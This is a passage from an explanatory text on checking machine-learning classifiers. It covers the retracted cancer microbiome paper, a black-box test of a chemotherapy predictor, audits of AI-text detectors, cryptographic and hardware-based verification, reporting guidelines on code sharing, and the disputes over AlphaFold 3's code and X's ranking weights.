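In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the technical variables used in the normalisation, with no microbial data, and got a median AUC of 0.975. When they divided the samples by centre, as the defence had done, the code for the place that supplied the tissue alone predicted the cancer with a median AUC of 0.92. A high score within one centre is therefore weak evidence of microbes specific to a cancer, though these results do not prove that the original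 classifiers recognised hospitals.

**The signal remained after a full rerun.** The team processed 15,512 samples with the critics' method and the complete human genome, and kept only 294 genera known to live in or on people. A classifier choosing among 24 cancers reached an average AUC of 0.965 on whole-genome tumour samples. This is the best evidence in the defence because the rerun excluded most of the human reads. But the samples came from the same hospitals, so the objection about tissue sources still applies.

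### Retraction

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four months after the defence appeared. According to the notice, reprinted by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers had considered both the criticism and the reply, and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted that the retraction was warranted but still maintained that the paper's main conclusions were true. Other researchers had cited the paper 610 times.

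### Studies built on the matrix

A table of microbes in 17,625 samples saved other researchers a huge amount of computing and the trouble of applying for the reads. The first reuse appeared within eight months of the original paper. By November 2020, *Identifying Robust Microbiota Signatures and Interpretable Rules to Distinguish Cancer Subtypes* had compared the Kraken matrix with the one from the team's second counting method. It reported 907 microbes in both and presented this as a sign of reproducibility. But both matrices came from the same leftover reads, human ones included, so a microbe's presence in both is much weaker evidence than it looks.

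Gihawi and colleagues list 12 studies that used the data. Most used the normalised matrix, including one that predicted breast cancer survival from 15 microbes. Its model used *Methanothermus*, a microbe from very hot deep-sea vents, but the recount found no reads from it. Another study, which reported different microbes in the breast tumours of Asian, Black and white women, used the raw matrix, so the inflated counts affected it but the normalisation error did not.

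The corrections have come slowly. One of the 12 studies, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. After *Nature* retracted the paper that supplied its data, its authors reanalysed the data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* in December 2025, more than two years after Gihawi and colleagues named it. The journal *iMeta* issued an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) for a study of survival in adrenal cancer while the authors redid their analysis.

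These studies could not confirm one another because they all relied on the same faulty matrix. Ten research groups that find microbial signatures in it provide little more evidence than one. Even a careful group might not have noticed a problem. It could have split its patients properly, locked its model and reported everything, and still have obtained a high score from values that marked the type of cancer.

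The original team's 2022 study of fungi in tumours had a similar problem with its counts. Ge and colleagues traced the reads for one of its most abundant fungi, *Trichosporon asahii*, to an 80-letter stretch of the fungus's published genome. In a sample of normal lung tissue, 99.99% of more than 54 million matching reads hit that stretch. Of its 80 letters, 58 were identical to a piece of artificial DNA that laboratories use in sequencing, so the reads could have appeared even if the fungus was absent.

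Ge and colleagues have released a replacement matrix for 5,734 TCGA samples. It is much better but not clean, and they think its most common species are probably mostly contaminants from skin or laboratories. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, who reused part of it, also published their own tables, warning that these probably contain contamination and false matches and are suitable only for generating hypotheses. The 2020 team had also warned about contamination and tried to remove it. A warning is therefore unlikely to be enough unless people who reuse a matrix also check the original reads for the microbes on which their conclusions depend.

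### New tumour collections

Gihawi, Wood and colleagues looked for the signatures in tumours from outside TCGA, using whole genomes from 8,908 patients in the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. The technical differences between these samples were smaller, so the data did not need the normalisation. They adapted the original code to train a classifier for each tumour site.

The classifiers had a median AUC of 0.85, but their median positive predictive value, the share of positive answers that are right, was only 0.18. Both are possible because each cancer is a small part of the collection, so false alarms outnumber correct positive answers, as they did for the ear clinic when few visitors had the disease.

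Only colorectal cancer stood out, with a positive predictive value of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for mouth cancer and 0.39 for cancers of the upper digestive tract. Healthy people also have plenty of bacteria in all these places. Of the 85 genera that marked colorectal tumours in the corrected TCGA data, 69 also did so in the British data, so this signature has held up in different patients, hospitals and laboratories.

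Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, examined 16,369 tumour genomes from the same British project with stricter filtering. They first tested their method on a simulated sample of more than 300 million purely human reads. Filtering with the previous standard human genome alone left 5 million reads, while the new method left none. They also mixed human and microbial DNA in the laboratory and found skin bacteria that nobody had added, even after sterile handling. To remove such contaminants from the tumour data, they scored each species by how evenly it appeared across the different cancers, since bacteria from skin or reagents turn up in all of them at similar rates.

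After this cleaning, they could not distinguish the microbial signal from background in most types of cancer. Tumours of the mouth and digestive tract did contain real microbial communities, including fungi and, in some cases, a single-celled parasite. The two British studies used data from the same project and share a co-author, Henry Wood, so their agreement is better evidence that the result holds across methods than that it holds across patients.

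Neither study rules out rare microbes in other tumours, and sequencing data can reveal a microbe that is actually present. In TCGA's cervical samples, Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 reads of some type of HPV in 50 of 64 tumours but only one of 66 non-tumour samples.

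## Testing a classifier whose data or workings stay private

After their work on the Duke predictors, Baggerly and Coombes of MD Anderson tested another predictor of the same kind, from a Danish company called the Medical Prognosis Institute. The company had its own method of using cancer cell lines to predict how patients would respond to chemotherapy, and it wanted to protect that method. Baggerly and Coombes agreed to test the finished predictor without learning how the company had built it.

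### A chemotherapy predictor tested as a black box

Wang, Baggerly and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Validation of a Model Using Cell Line Chemosensitivity to Predict Response*, describe the exchange:

1. The MD Anderson researchers chose datasets of cancer patients with microarray measurements of their tumours.
2. They sent the company a list of the drugs those patients had received.
3. The company trained a model for each drug on the NCI60 cell lines and returned it in locked form, as lists of genes and code that turned a patient's measurements into a score.
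4. The researchers ran the code themselves and compared the scores with what had happened to the patients.

The first step was the hardest. In December 2010 they searched the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive of microarray data, and found far fewer usable datasets than they had expected:

| Condition | Datasets left |
|---|---|
| At least 100 files from a suitable chip | 203 |
| Not a subset of another dataset | 191 |
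| Samples from patients' tumours | 102 |
| At least 100 different patients | 74 |
| A known outcome for every patient and the same treatment for all | 23 |
| Drugs that the company's method could handle | 3 |

Many datasets could not be used because the researchers who posted them had left out the patients' treatments or outcomes. The company set the last condition. Its method needed drugs whose effective dose varied more than tenfold across the cell lines, which excluded common drugs such as tamoxifen and cyclophosphamide.

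The score did slightly better than chance on all three datasets. Its AUC was 0.65 for 120 breast cancer patients and 0.62 for 130 patients with Hodgkin lymphoma, and the lower end of the margin of error was 0.52 for both. For 161 leukaemia patients, the score correlated weakly (−0.18) with the number of cancer cells left after three days of treatment.

Doctors already had information that was about as useful as the score. For the breast cancer patients, tumour grade, tumour size and age gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding the score raised it to 0.67, but the margins of error overlapped heavily. For Hodgkin lymphoma, adding the score to age and stage raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.70. When Wang and colleagues applied a cut-off, as a doctor choosing a drug would have to, the score did no better than chance on either dataset. They concluded that the effect was real but too small to change how doctors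 treat patients.

The Hodgkin result is also less secure than its AUC suggests. The samples came from Vancouver, where treatment had worked for 82 of 100 patients, and Nebraska, where it had worked for 10 of 30. The score did not predict whether treatment had worked among the Nebraska patients, though 30 people are too few to show much. After the researchers corrected for differences between the two sources, the chance that a useless score would do this well rose from 2% to 6%.

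The company could have cheated, because the patients' outcomes were mostly public and a list of drugs might have been enough to find the datasets. Wang and colleagues wanted a dataset whose outcomes the company could not see, but none was available. They state that the company did not use the three datasets to develop its models, and the modest scores make cheating unlikely. Three of the six researchers worked for the company, which also funded the three from MD Anderson. These ties would be more worrying if the study had found that the predictor worked well.

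"Black box" is a slightly misleading name for this test, because Wang and colleagues posted the gene lists and scoring code online, so the company kept secret only how the model was built. Sellers of classifiers usually let outsiders submit items and read the answers but keep the model itself private.

### Commercial detectors of AI-written text

Programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text are a current example. Teachers and editors use them to look for undisclosed AI writing, so a false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating. Vendors sell access to the detector but not its weights or training data, and some do not allow outside tests at all. Turnitin, which makes a popular detector, declined to make it available for testing, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*

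Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one. The two University of Chicago researchers took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including reviews, blog posts, news articles, résumés and extracts from novels. They then had four language models write a counterpart of similar length and content for each passage. Every detector gives a score from 0 to 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, the results were:

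| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed, depending on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

In a second comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best for each detector on each kind of text. For Originality.ai this was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With these cut-offs, its miss rate stayed below 5% for every kind of text and every language model. But they had tuned the cut-offs on the same passages they used for the test. A university could expect similar results only if it collected its own labelled texts and tuned the detector on them.

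Another weakness is that the human passages may have been in the classifier's training data. Auditors choose old texts because they predate modern language models, but developers also train on old public texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents from open datasets, including 15 million reviews and 7 million books. Its benchmark used texts from Project Gutenberg, Amazon and Yelp, which also supplied passages for the Chicago audit. Nobody outside Pangram can tell whether any of the audit's 1,992 passages were in the training set. If some were, the false alarm rate of zero may be too low. Emi and Spero raise the same concern about their competitors, whose training sets they do not know.

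Testing a classifier on private texts largely avoids the risk that it was trained on them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had access to the essays of applicants to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from 2020 to 2022, before applicants had ChatGPT, and it is unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts. They could not measure how many AI-written essays it missed in later years, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

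### The same detectors on harder texts

An auditor can generate new AI passages for the test, so the detector cannot have trained on them, but the miss rate still depends on how the auditor prompts for them. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages by 99 authors from before 2022, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three language models then wrote on matching topics, both by imitating an author's style after reading five of their passages and by answering a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

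The detectors missed at most 2 of the 297 plain texts. Of the 297 imitations, Pangram missed 30 (10%), GPTZero 32 (11%) and Originality.ai 53 (18%). Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with miss rates of 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini had written. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6%.

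Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai raised 19, 16 of them on fiction. By the method Tötsch and Hoffmann used for small test sets, no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 60. The real uncertainty is larger, because each author supplied five passages and established authors may not write like students.

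A third audit, by researchers at the University of Notre Dame, used abstracts of academic papers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model rewrite 642 of them or write new ones from the full articles. They then put the results through Undetectable AI, one of several "humanizer" programs that reword AI text so that detectors miss it. *Synthetic Sources?* describes a smaller check of the same two leading detectors with 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 new AI texts, on which neither made a mistake. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and the larger audits together give very different pictures of Pangram:

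| Audit | Human texts flagged | Kind of AI text | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | Counterparts of the human passages | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | Abstracts, news, Reddit posts and Wikipedia pages | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | Plain requests | 0% |
| Epoch AI | The same 495 | Imitations of an author | 10% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | 0 of 306 | New abstracts written from the article | 2.6% |
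| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | The same 306 | AI versions after Undetectable AI | 98.5% |

In the Chicago audit, Jabarian and Imas had also tried a humanizer, StealthGPT, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, whereas humanizers nearly always worked against it in the Notre Dame audit. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different humanizers, texts and versions of the detector, but neither audit gives a general miss rate.

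### What an outside run adds to a result matrix

Outsiders who can run a classifier can change an item and see how the answer changes. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the wording of abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the improved versions. A table of predictions on finished texts could not have shown this effect. Whether these flags are errors depends on a university's rules, because some universities allow students to polish their own writing with AI.

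Outsiders learn less from running a classifier on texts whose correct labels nobody knows. Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may make more mistakes on their prose. It flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests that AI use explains the higher rate, but those abstracts were public and could have been in its training set.

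Comparing two detectors does not settle such cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. In 108 of the 118, GPTZero labelled the article human and Pangram labelled it AI. Because the test allowed only those two labels, at least one detector must be wrong in each disagreement, but the comparison can't show which. Both could also be wrong on articles where they agree.

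Outsiders can also learn little about why a detector classifies a text as it does. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, but this is a correlation in a sample that includes rewritten texts. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram's founder has called the system a black box because nobody can trace how it reaches a result.

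Vendors can also replace a detector without notice, so an audit describes only the version tested. An outsider who sees only the answers cannot directly check that customers get the same model. The vendor also often knows who is testing. GPTZero gave Isley and his colleagues free access, and Pangram did the same for the Notre Dame team. There is no sign that either company treated these researchers differently from paying customers, but this kind of audit could not rule it out.

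### Who must be trusted in each arrangement

Several other arrangements let outsiders test a classifier while some of the material stays private. Each requires trust in different people:

| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded challenge | The organisers, to keep the answers secret and score fairly | Whether the predictions came from the model that the team describes |
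| Sending the model to the data | The data holder, to run the model as supplied and report every result | How the developers built the model; for readers, whether the labels are right |
| Running the test on secure hardware | The maker of the hardware | Whether the model had already seen the test items |
| Controlled access | The data holder, to admit critics as well as friends | For anyone without access, the whole analysis |
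| Cryptographic proof of a score | Whoever chose and labelled the test items | Whether the model had trained on them; whether the labels are right |

### Blinded challenges

In a blinded challenge, the organisers give teams the items but withhold the answers, which nobody has published. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers score them. Each submission is an ordinary result matrix with one prediction per item. Withholding the answers rules out tuning on the test labels, the main doubt about the 2013 study.

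The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) runs such challenges for predictors of the effects of genetic variants. In its Annotate-All-Missense challenge, teams score missense variants across the genome in advance, and assessors test the scores on variants that experts classify later. No one has to keep the answers secret, because they do not exist when the teams submit their scores. However, as with AlphaMissense, experts may have consulted similar scores when they classified the variants.

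The US National Cancer Institute and a group called DREAM sponsored another challenge on the problem that the Duke team had claimed to solve, at least for cells in a dish. The 44 teams received gene activity and other measurements for 35 breast cancer cell lines, along with how each line had reacted to 28 drugs. They had to predict how 18 other lines would react.

With so many teams and so few test items, the winner may simply be lucky. If 44 people tossed a coin to guess a yes-or-no answer for each of 18 cell lines, there would be about an even chance that at least one got 14 or more right. Using 28 drugs reduces this risk, but the best score in a challenge still tends to overstate how well the winner will do next time.

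### Moving the model or granting access to the data

Hospitals often cannot release patients' records, but a developer can usually send its model to the hospital for testing. The Danish company did this when it sent its code to Houston. The developer then has to trust the data holder not to copy the model, which was not a problem in that case because the company let the researchers publish the code.

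Secure hardware can reduce how much trust both sides need. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and they can issue a signed statement of which program ran inside it. An auditor could run a test there without seeing the weights, and readers could use the statement to check that the result came from a particular model and test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this idea to AI safety tests, and proposes using it for systems that assess grant applications.

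With controlled access, outsiders get the data themselves instead. Gihawi and colleagues used it to recount the microbes in the cancer samples. Wang and colleagues used it in testing the Danish predictor. The public archive lacked records for 92 leukaemia patients from the original study, so they got them from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital under a formal agreement. The company's score had weakly predicted how many cancer cells remained after three days, but it did not predict how long these 92 patients stayed free of the disease. Anyone who wants to repeat that analysis also needs an agreement with the hospital.

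### Cryptographic proofs of a score

A developer can also prove a score without letting anyone else run the model. The technique is a zero-knowledge proof, a file that convinces whoever checks it that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply it to classifiers as follows:

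1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly be different if any weight changed.
2. The developer runs the model on a public test set.
3. For each answer, the developer generates a proof that weights with this hash produced it.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the accuracy from the answers. Alternatively, a further proof can confirm only the accuracy or the confusion matrix and keep the answers secret.

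Customers can later ask for a proof of an answer they received. If the hash in the proof matches the published one, the answer came from the model with the proven score. This addresses the worry that auditors and customers might get different models.

The main drawback is computing time. For a small image classifier with about 20,000 weights, one proof took 3.1 seconds to generate and 0.03 seconds to check, so generating proofs for a test set of 10,000 images would take nearly nine hours on the same machine. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, a single proof took 46 minutes, and each word or part of a word the model writes requires a new proof.

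The proof also doesn't show whether there was leakage. The ear clinic's Classifier A could get a valid proof of 80 right out of 100 despite its 20 copied photographs. A dishonest developer could train a model on the public test set and then prove a perfect score. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring the developer to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer can then no longer adapt the model to those texts, but may already have trained on them if they were public. The auditor can avoid this by writing new ones.

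They also report much faster proofs. For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), they estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the separate operations on artificial inputs and added up the times, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer. Even at the estimated speed, a test with 1,000 texts would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models. The developer also has to prepare the commitment once, which takes a few minutes.

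Proofs about the training itself would be more useful to an outsider worried about leakage. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a hidden training set and proves that the weights came from training on it. An outsider can then send a program to run on the hidden data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. In principle the program could count how many test items also appear in the training set, a check outsiders can't make for AlphaMissense or the text detectors. The process is slow because every step of training needs its own proof. Liang and colleagues put the time at more than five minutes per step for a network with 3.5 million weights. ZkAudit also reveals the model's design.

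These methods don't protect against false data, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges. A proof would have confirmed that the Duke predictors came from their training labels, even though some of those labels were reversed. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a proof of training for XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. The cancer microbiome classifiers also used gradient boosting, and a similar proof would have shown that they came from the published matrix, but not that the counts in the matrix were wrong.

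## What journals, conferences and reporting guidelines now require

Developers rarely offer outsiders secure hardware or cryptographic proofs, so most readers depend on what a research team publishes. Journals, conferences and expert groups have tried to improve what gets published with rules that may require researchers to deposit their data, describe their methods in detail, or release their code unless they can give a reason not to.

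### Deposited data

Geneticists who worked with microarrays, the chips behind the Duke predictors, wrote an early rule on data. In 2001 their Microarray Gene Expression Data Society published MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment). Researchers who follow it supply:

- the raw measurements from every chip;
- the processed measurements on which the paper's conclusions rest;
- a description of every sample, such as the type of tumour or the dose of a drug;
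- the design of the experiment, including which file belongs to which sample;
- the gene that each spot on the chip measures;
- the laboratory and data-processing methods.

*Nature* and its sister journals adopted MIAME in 2002. According to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, they also required authors to deposit their microarray data in a public archive before submitting a paper. In *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, Oliver (2003) announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would insist on MIAME, except where a chip had only been used to pick out a few genes for closer study, but would be "less strict" about archives. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) urged all journals, on the society's behalf, to make deposit a condition of publication. Most scientific journals had adopted MIAME by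 2009, according to Brazma (2009) in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*.

Compliance was much weaker. According to *MiMiR* (2008), the requirements were often not enforced, and most datasets in public archives came with too little information about the experiment for anyone to reuse them.

For *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers. *Nature Genetics* had published all 18 in 2005 and 2006, several years after the *Nature* journals made data deposit compulsory. The analysts reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies, and failed with the other ten, mainly because the data were not available. The sample is small, so the failure rate among similar papers could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, but even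 a third would be high under a compulsory rule.

A matrix that fully met the MIAME standard would have included the row and column names that Baggerly and Coombes had to work out for Duke's data. But the society designed MIAME for people who run experiments, and the Duke group had mostly reused other people's measurements. MIAME also doesn't cover the classifier, so a laboratory can deposit every measurement and still withhold the weights, the cut-off and the list of training samples.

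### Described methods

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should describe, including its classifier. The main one for medical prediction is TRIPOD, which covers models that diagnose a disease or predict its course. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated it to cover machine learning. Among other things, authors should explain how they handled a class with few examples.

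That item bears directly on the preterm-birth studies, because a team that has to write down how and when it created artificial records may notice that it did so before setting the test records aside or, failing that, a reviewer may. With a full description, Voets and colleagues would also not have had to guess how Google had rescaled its pixel values. A full description would not have exposed the errors at Duke, because a team could describe its method perfectly and still have the labels reversed.

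In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for machine learning in any science. Three concern leakage. Authors have to explain how they kept the test data out of every preparatory step, how they handled duplicates and related items, and why the classifier could legitimately use each input. The cancer microbiome team normalised its samples together before training any classifiers, so it would have had to justify that order. But the answers record what authors believe they did, so outsiders still need the code and data to verify them.

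Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of papers affected by leakage covered 17 fields in 2022 and 30 by May 2024, so the problem extends well beyond medicine. The increase partly reflects how many people have looked for leakage, so it doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common.

### How often authors share their code

Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, measured code sharing by authors who know about TRIPOD. Their sample was 3,967 open-access papers that cite TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI and that develop, update or test a prediction model. They used a language model to find statements about code and checked its answers against those of two human readers on 500 papers. The model identified links to code correctly 92% of the time.

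Only 482 of the papers (12.2%) shared code. Of these, 75 put it in an appendix and 27 on a website that the team's software could not read, which left 380 whose code the team could examine. Another 38 links led nowhere useful, usually because the address was wrong or the files were private. The 380 collections of files, known as repositories, varied a good deal:

| What the repository contained | Share of the 380 |
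|---|---|
| A README file, which introduces the code | 80.5% |
| A README that explains the purpose and the expected output | 52.1% |
| A list of the other software needed | 37.6% |
| The versions of that software | 21.6% |
| Data, or a sample of data | 37.1% |
| Automatic tests of the code | 3.9% |

The 37.1% comes to 141 repositories, or about 3.6% of all the papers. Some of the other teams may have put their data elsewhere, and a sample can be just a few rows that show the format. Even so, an outsider could rerun the full analysis for very few of these papers. Code alone would have shown that a preterm-birth team oversampled too early, but it would not reveal copied photographs in a test set like the ear clinic's.

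Exact reruns are even harder. Random numbers were used in 286 of the repositories, and 102 of those did not fix the seed, the starting number that makes a random calculation give the same result each time. Sounack and colleagues also cite an attempt to rerun thousands of Python notebooks linked to biomedical papers, in which only 5.3% of the notebooks ran from start to finish.

A guideline's wording may affect how often researchers share code. The original TRIPOD checklist has no item on code, but the TRIPOD+AI checklist does. Among papers from 2025, 29.7% of those citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing only the original. Researchers who cite TRIPOD+AI may already be more used to sharing code, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the guideline.

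Journals differ even more. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the review, 17 had no paper that shared code. *npj Digital Medicine*, whose editors reserve the right to decline a paper if important code is missing, had one of the best records, yet 12 of its 28 papers in the review did not share code. Journals with high rates of sharing did not necessarily have better-documented code.

The review is the first of five stages in writing an extension called TRIPOD-Code. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, an expert survey and consensus meetings will come next, followed by a checklist covering the code for preparing data, building the model and testing it.

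Research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs has similar problems. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 of an estimated 1,585 papers from 2019 to 2023. They checked each for nine kinds of problem in the experiment's design or reporting, such as failing to test on unseen data. They found 427 problems, a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

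They also scored each paper's reproducibility, using 27 yes-or-no questions about whether others could identify, obtain and reuse its data, methods and results. The papers ranged from nearly perfect to lacking almost everything, and almost half gave too little information for an easy reproduction. Many papers in this field publish enough scores for an outsider to check the arithmetic, as Bowes, Hall and Gray did. In an earlier audit, members of the same team found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers.

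### "No" is an acceptable answer

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions and print it in the paper. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and justify the answer. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) includes the full checklist, with the conference's guidance, at the end.

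One question is whether the paper gives open access to its data and code. The guidance encourages release but treats "no" as "an acceptable answer". Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Other questions are stricter. Authors must provide some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the main results, even if they release no data or code. For a new model, this could be the trained model, website access to it, or instructions for building it. If the model is closed, access can be limited to registered users. Authors also report how they divided the data and chose the settings, and how large the margins of error are.

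Google's breast-screening paper would probably have passed the question about code, because McKinney and colleagues gave a reason for withholding theirs. It might have had more trouble with the question about settings, since it left many of them out. The question about margins of error would have helped readers of the small studies that Tötsch and Hoffmann collected, because nearly all of those studies reported no margins of error. None of the questions would have caught a copied test item, because authors who don't know an item was copied can answer every question honestly.

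In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload their code for the reviewers, who must keep it confidential. Under its code of ethics, authors should give enough information for others to reproduce their results, but also keep personal information in datasets to a minimum and put safeguards on models that people could easily misuse.

Conferences can also encourage people to check published work. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. It is an official part of the December 2026 conference in Sydney and welcomes failures to reproduce a result as much as successes, which gives researchers a recognised place to publish the kind of work for which Baggerly and Coombes struggled to find a journal. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*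 limits the track to claims published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences and journals, which excludes nearly all the medical studies described so far. Sharing code is only "strongly recommended".

### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

The argument over AlphaFold 3's publication shows how a leading journal applied its own rules on code, although AlphaFold 3 is not a classifier. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built it to predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug.

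*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, which a programmer still has to turn into a working program, and a website that allowed ten predictions a day. The site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could enter a new drug candidate. Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that outsiders therefore could not test predictions for such molecules, which were among the paper's central claims. The daily limit also meant that one person would have needed 100 days to check 1,000 predictions.

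Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who signed the letter, reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for its code but never received it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and he did not get to review the revised version.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said that the journal tries to make code available but can't always do so, and that when it can't, editors ask for an alternative such as pseudocode. She said editors weigh many factors, including biosecurity and ethics, but did not say which factor decided this case.

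Biosecurity is a doubtful explanation for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. GEN reports that John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told the press that more than 50 experts had been consulted and that the benefits far outweighed the added risks. Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* quotes Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind giving a commercial reason, that the company had to avoid "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

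Both sides could cite *Nature*'s policy, which required authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications" but let editors decide whether authors had to release all of it. In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* argued that journals should work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research and do not publish it in peer-reviewed journals. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as open software, objected that the journal seemed to expect code from academics but not from companies.

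After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. The terms allowed only non-commercial use, and anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to a mailing list post that day (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). The protesters got much of what they had asked for, but they got it six months after publication, and from the company rather than through the journal's rule.

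### X's code without its settings

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published code instead of a result matrix. It released much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, but not the data and settings that decide the outcome. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished list of posts to its source.

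X's program gathers some 1,700 posts for a user, and a set of models estimates how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it and so on. The program then adds these chances up:

score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

where each *p* is the chance of one kind of reaction and each *w* is how much that reaction counts. The published code contains 30 of these weights, all set to zero. With those values every post scores zero. X sets the real ones elsewhere, and they can reverse the order of two posts:

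| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as much as a like | Score if a reply counts 27 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Post B | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The two posts are invented, but the factor of 27 comes from documentation that accompanied X's 2023 release.

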